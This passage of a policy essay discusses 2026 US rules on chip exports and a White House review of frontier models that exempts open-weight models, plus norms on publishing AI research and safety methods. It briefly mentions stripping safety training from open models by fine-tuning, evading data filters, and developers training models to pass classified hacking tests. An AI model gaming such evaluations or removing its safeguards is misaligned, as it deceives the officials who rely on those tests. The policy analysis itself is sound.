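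Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts as about 15,800 units, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The table shows how long that many chips would take to do jobs from earlier cases if the work were split evenly among them.

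| Job | GPU-hours | Time on 760 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a filtered model, as in *Deep Ignorance* | 34 | Under 3 minutes |
| Making DeepSeek-R1 from its base model | 147,000 | About 8 days |
| Training R1's base model, at $2 an hour | About 3 million | Over 5 months |

The rule could therefore slow a company that trains large base models, which is one of the government's stated aims. It would hardly affect someone who only wants to fine-tune an existing model. It may still reduce proliferation indirectly, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, and delaying their releases would delay everybody who downloads them. That would include researchers and small firms that use the models for legitimate work.

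The new rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule had placed export controls on both chips and model weights, but Hogan Lovells (2025) explains that its weight controls applied to closed models. According to Morrison Foerster, the repeal removed the export category for weights. The United States therefore still controls exports of chips, a scarce physical input, much as it controls uranium, but it has dropped its export control on weights, which are files.

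### A review that leaves out open models

The American government also began reviewing the models themselves in 2026. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified test of hacking ability and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing.

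On 4 August, officials showed the main AI companies the details of the White House framework for testing AI models. People familiar with the details told reporters that the review covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Open-weight models were exempt, though the government might review them later if their abilities advanced suddenly. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. These accounts could be incomplete because the framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

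The exemption seems backwards to anyone worried about irreversible releases. A month's warning is most useful for a model that nobody can withdraw, because a company can still repair or withdraw a closed model if an unexpected problem appears.

The exemption is easier to defend if open models reliably trail closed ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months. The government could then test the best closed model to learn what anyone could download a year later, and software companies would have that long to fix the flaws such a model could find. Reviewing weaker models as well would take up their developers' time, and officials would learn little from it. This reasoning fails if an open model catches up suddenly, or if nobody acts on the warning.

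Even if the review covered American open models, it would leave a large gap because it would not cover Chinese ones such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Supporters of openness conclude that restrictions at home would mainly push users towards foreign models. Supporters of restriction can reply that this is a reason to seek agreements with other countries, since an American release would still be irreversible.

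### When to publish, and how much

The dispute over weights continues an older one about publishing research. A developer gains little by withholding a model that others can afford to reproduce. In February 2019, for example, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November. By then two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained a similar model with about $50,000 of cloud computing and put it online.

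Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publication helps attackers more than defenders. They thought that AI researchers had borrowed too readily from computer security, where publishing a flaw often leads somebody to fix it. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines, but there is no comparable fix for people's tendency to trust a convincing message. For attackers, the paper asked whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could absorb and apply it. For defenders, it asked whether publication would bring more people to work on a solution, whether a good solution existed, and how hard it would be to put in place.

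Tacit knowledge affects how well an attacker can absorb and apply what is published. When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in 2020, a paper was of little use to a reader who could not program the method. An AI agent can now do much of that programming, so the same paper may help more attackers than it would have then. It will also help more defenders, and the balance depends on whether a defence exists for them to build.

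Later writers applied similar reasoning to open models and reached different conclusions. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argued that the risks of releasing some future models could outweigh the benefits, and suggested other ways to share access. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) found that research on misuse had mostly failed to compare open models with what attackers could already use. Both positions are reasonable, because the first paper was mainly concerned with future models and the second assessed evidence about existing ones.

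Staged release is a compromise. A developer can first offer a model through its own servers, or give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them later if nothing alarming turns up. Suppose a delay of m months costs the public b in lost benefits each month. Let p be the probability that the release would cause serious harm, C the cost of that harm, and d the probability that the delay would reveal the problem in time. Waiting is worthwhile if

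p × d × C > m × b

If the harm would cancel out 1,000 months of benefits, p is 1 per cent and the delay lasts three months, then a 50 per cent chance of finding the problem makes waiting worth 5 months of benefits, more than the 3 months lost. With a 20 per cent chance, waiting is worth only 2 months, and the developer should publish. So the value of a delay depends heavily on the skill of the people testing the model. If they don't know how to fine-tune a model for hacking, a month's delay may mostly just postpone the benefits.

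### What secrecy costs small developers

Keeping methods secret also has a downside, because small companies will release models whether or not they know how to make them safe. If good practice stays inside a few large companies, a small developer has to rediscover it. The developer may train a model that refuses too little or too much, overlook a mistake that raises no error, or leave dangerous material in the training data because it has no tested filter. It cannot recall the model after publishing the weights.

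In *Open House*, the newsletter writer softcoded describes moving in 2026 from shaping the behaviour of Microsoft's models to doing the same work at Arcee AI, a company of about thirty people that releases open weights. The writer accepts that someone "with a weekend and a GPU" can strip out everything the company has taught its model, but says that the overwhelming majority of users never change a model and that other companies' products inherit its original behaviour. This is one worker's impression, and the writer has an interest in thinking the job useful. If it is right, safety training in an open model is worth doing well even though it cannot stop a determined attacker, because it protects ordinary users.

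Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to be open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights. For example, developers who filter data often don't report how much they removed or how much computing they spent on filtering, so others can't work out why filtering protected the *Deep Ignorance* models but not gpt-oss. The missing figures would fit in a paragraph, so they are concealed knowledge, or perhaps only neglected knowledge, and would be easy to share.

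Companies have some good reasons for withholding details. An attacker who reads a precise account of a filter learns which of the removed documents to train the model on. Methods for training a model to behave well can also train it to do other things, and a company that publishes them gives up part of its lead. Companies could publish test procedures, failed defences and the general design of filters, and share the lists of dangerous documents and the instructions for attacks only with vetted people.

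However, vetting tends to favour companies that officials already know. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes this complaint about the White House review. The large companies had seen the rules, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and a coalition from the left and right was asking the government to publish them. A small developer cannot prepare for a threshold that it is not allowed to read. Officials may have sound reasons to classify the hacking tests, since the tasks could help attackers or let developers train models to pass them. Those reasons apply much less to the rules about which models to submit and what happens to them afterwards.

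Publication would probably not be enough by itself. Much of what Checkhov brought to Glasgow was a sense of which details mattered, and judging whether a model's safety training has gone wrong seems to take similar experience. Large companies could lend staff to smaller ones, or hold office hours to answer their questions, as OpenAI's teams once did for colleagues. But engineers who know how to train a careful model usually know how to train a capable one too, so a company that lends out its safety experts may teach its rivals both.
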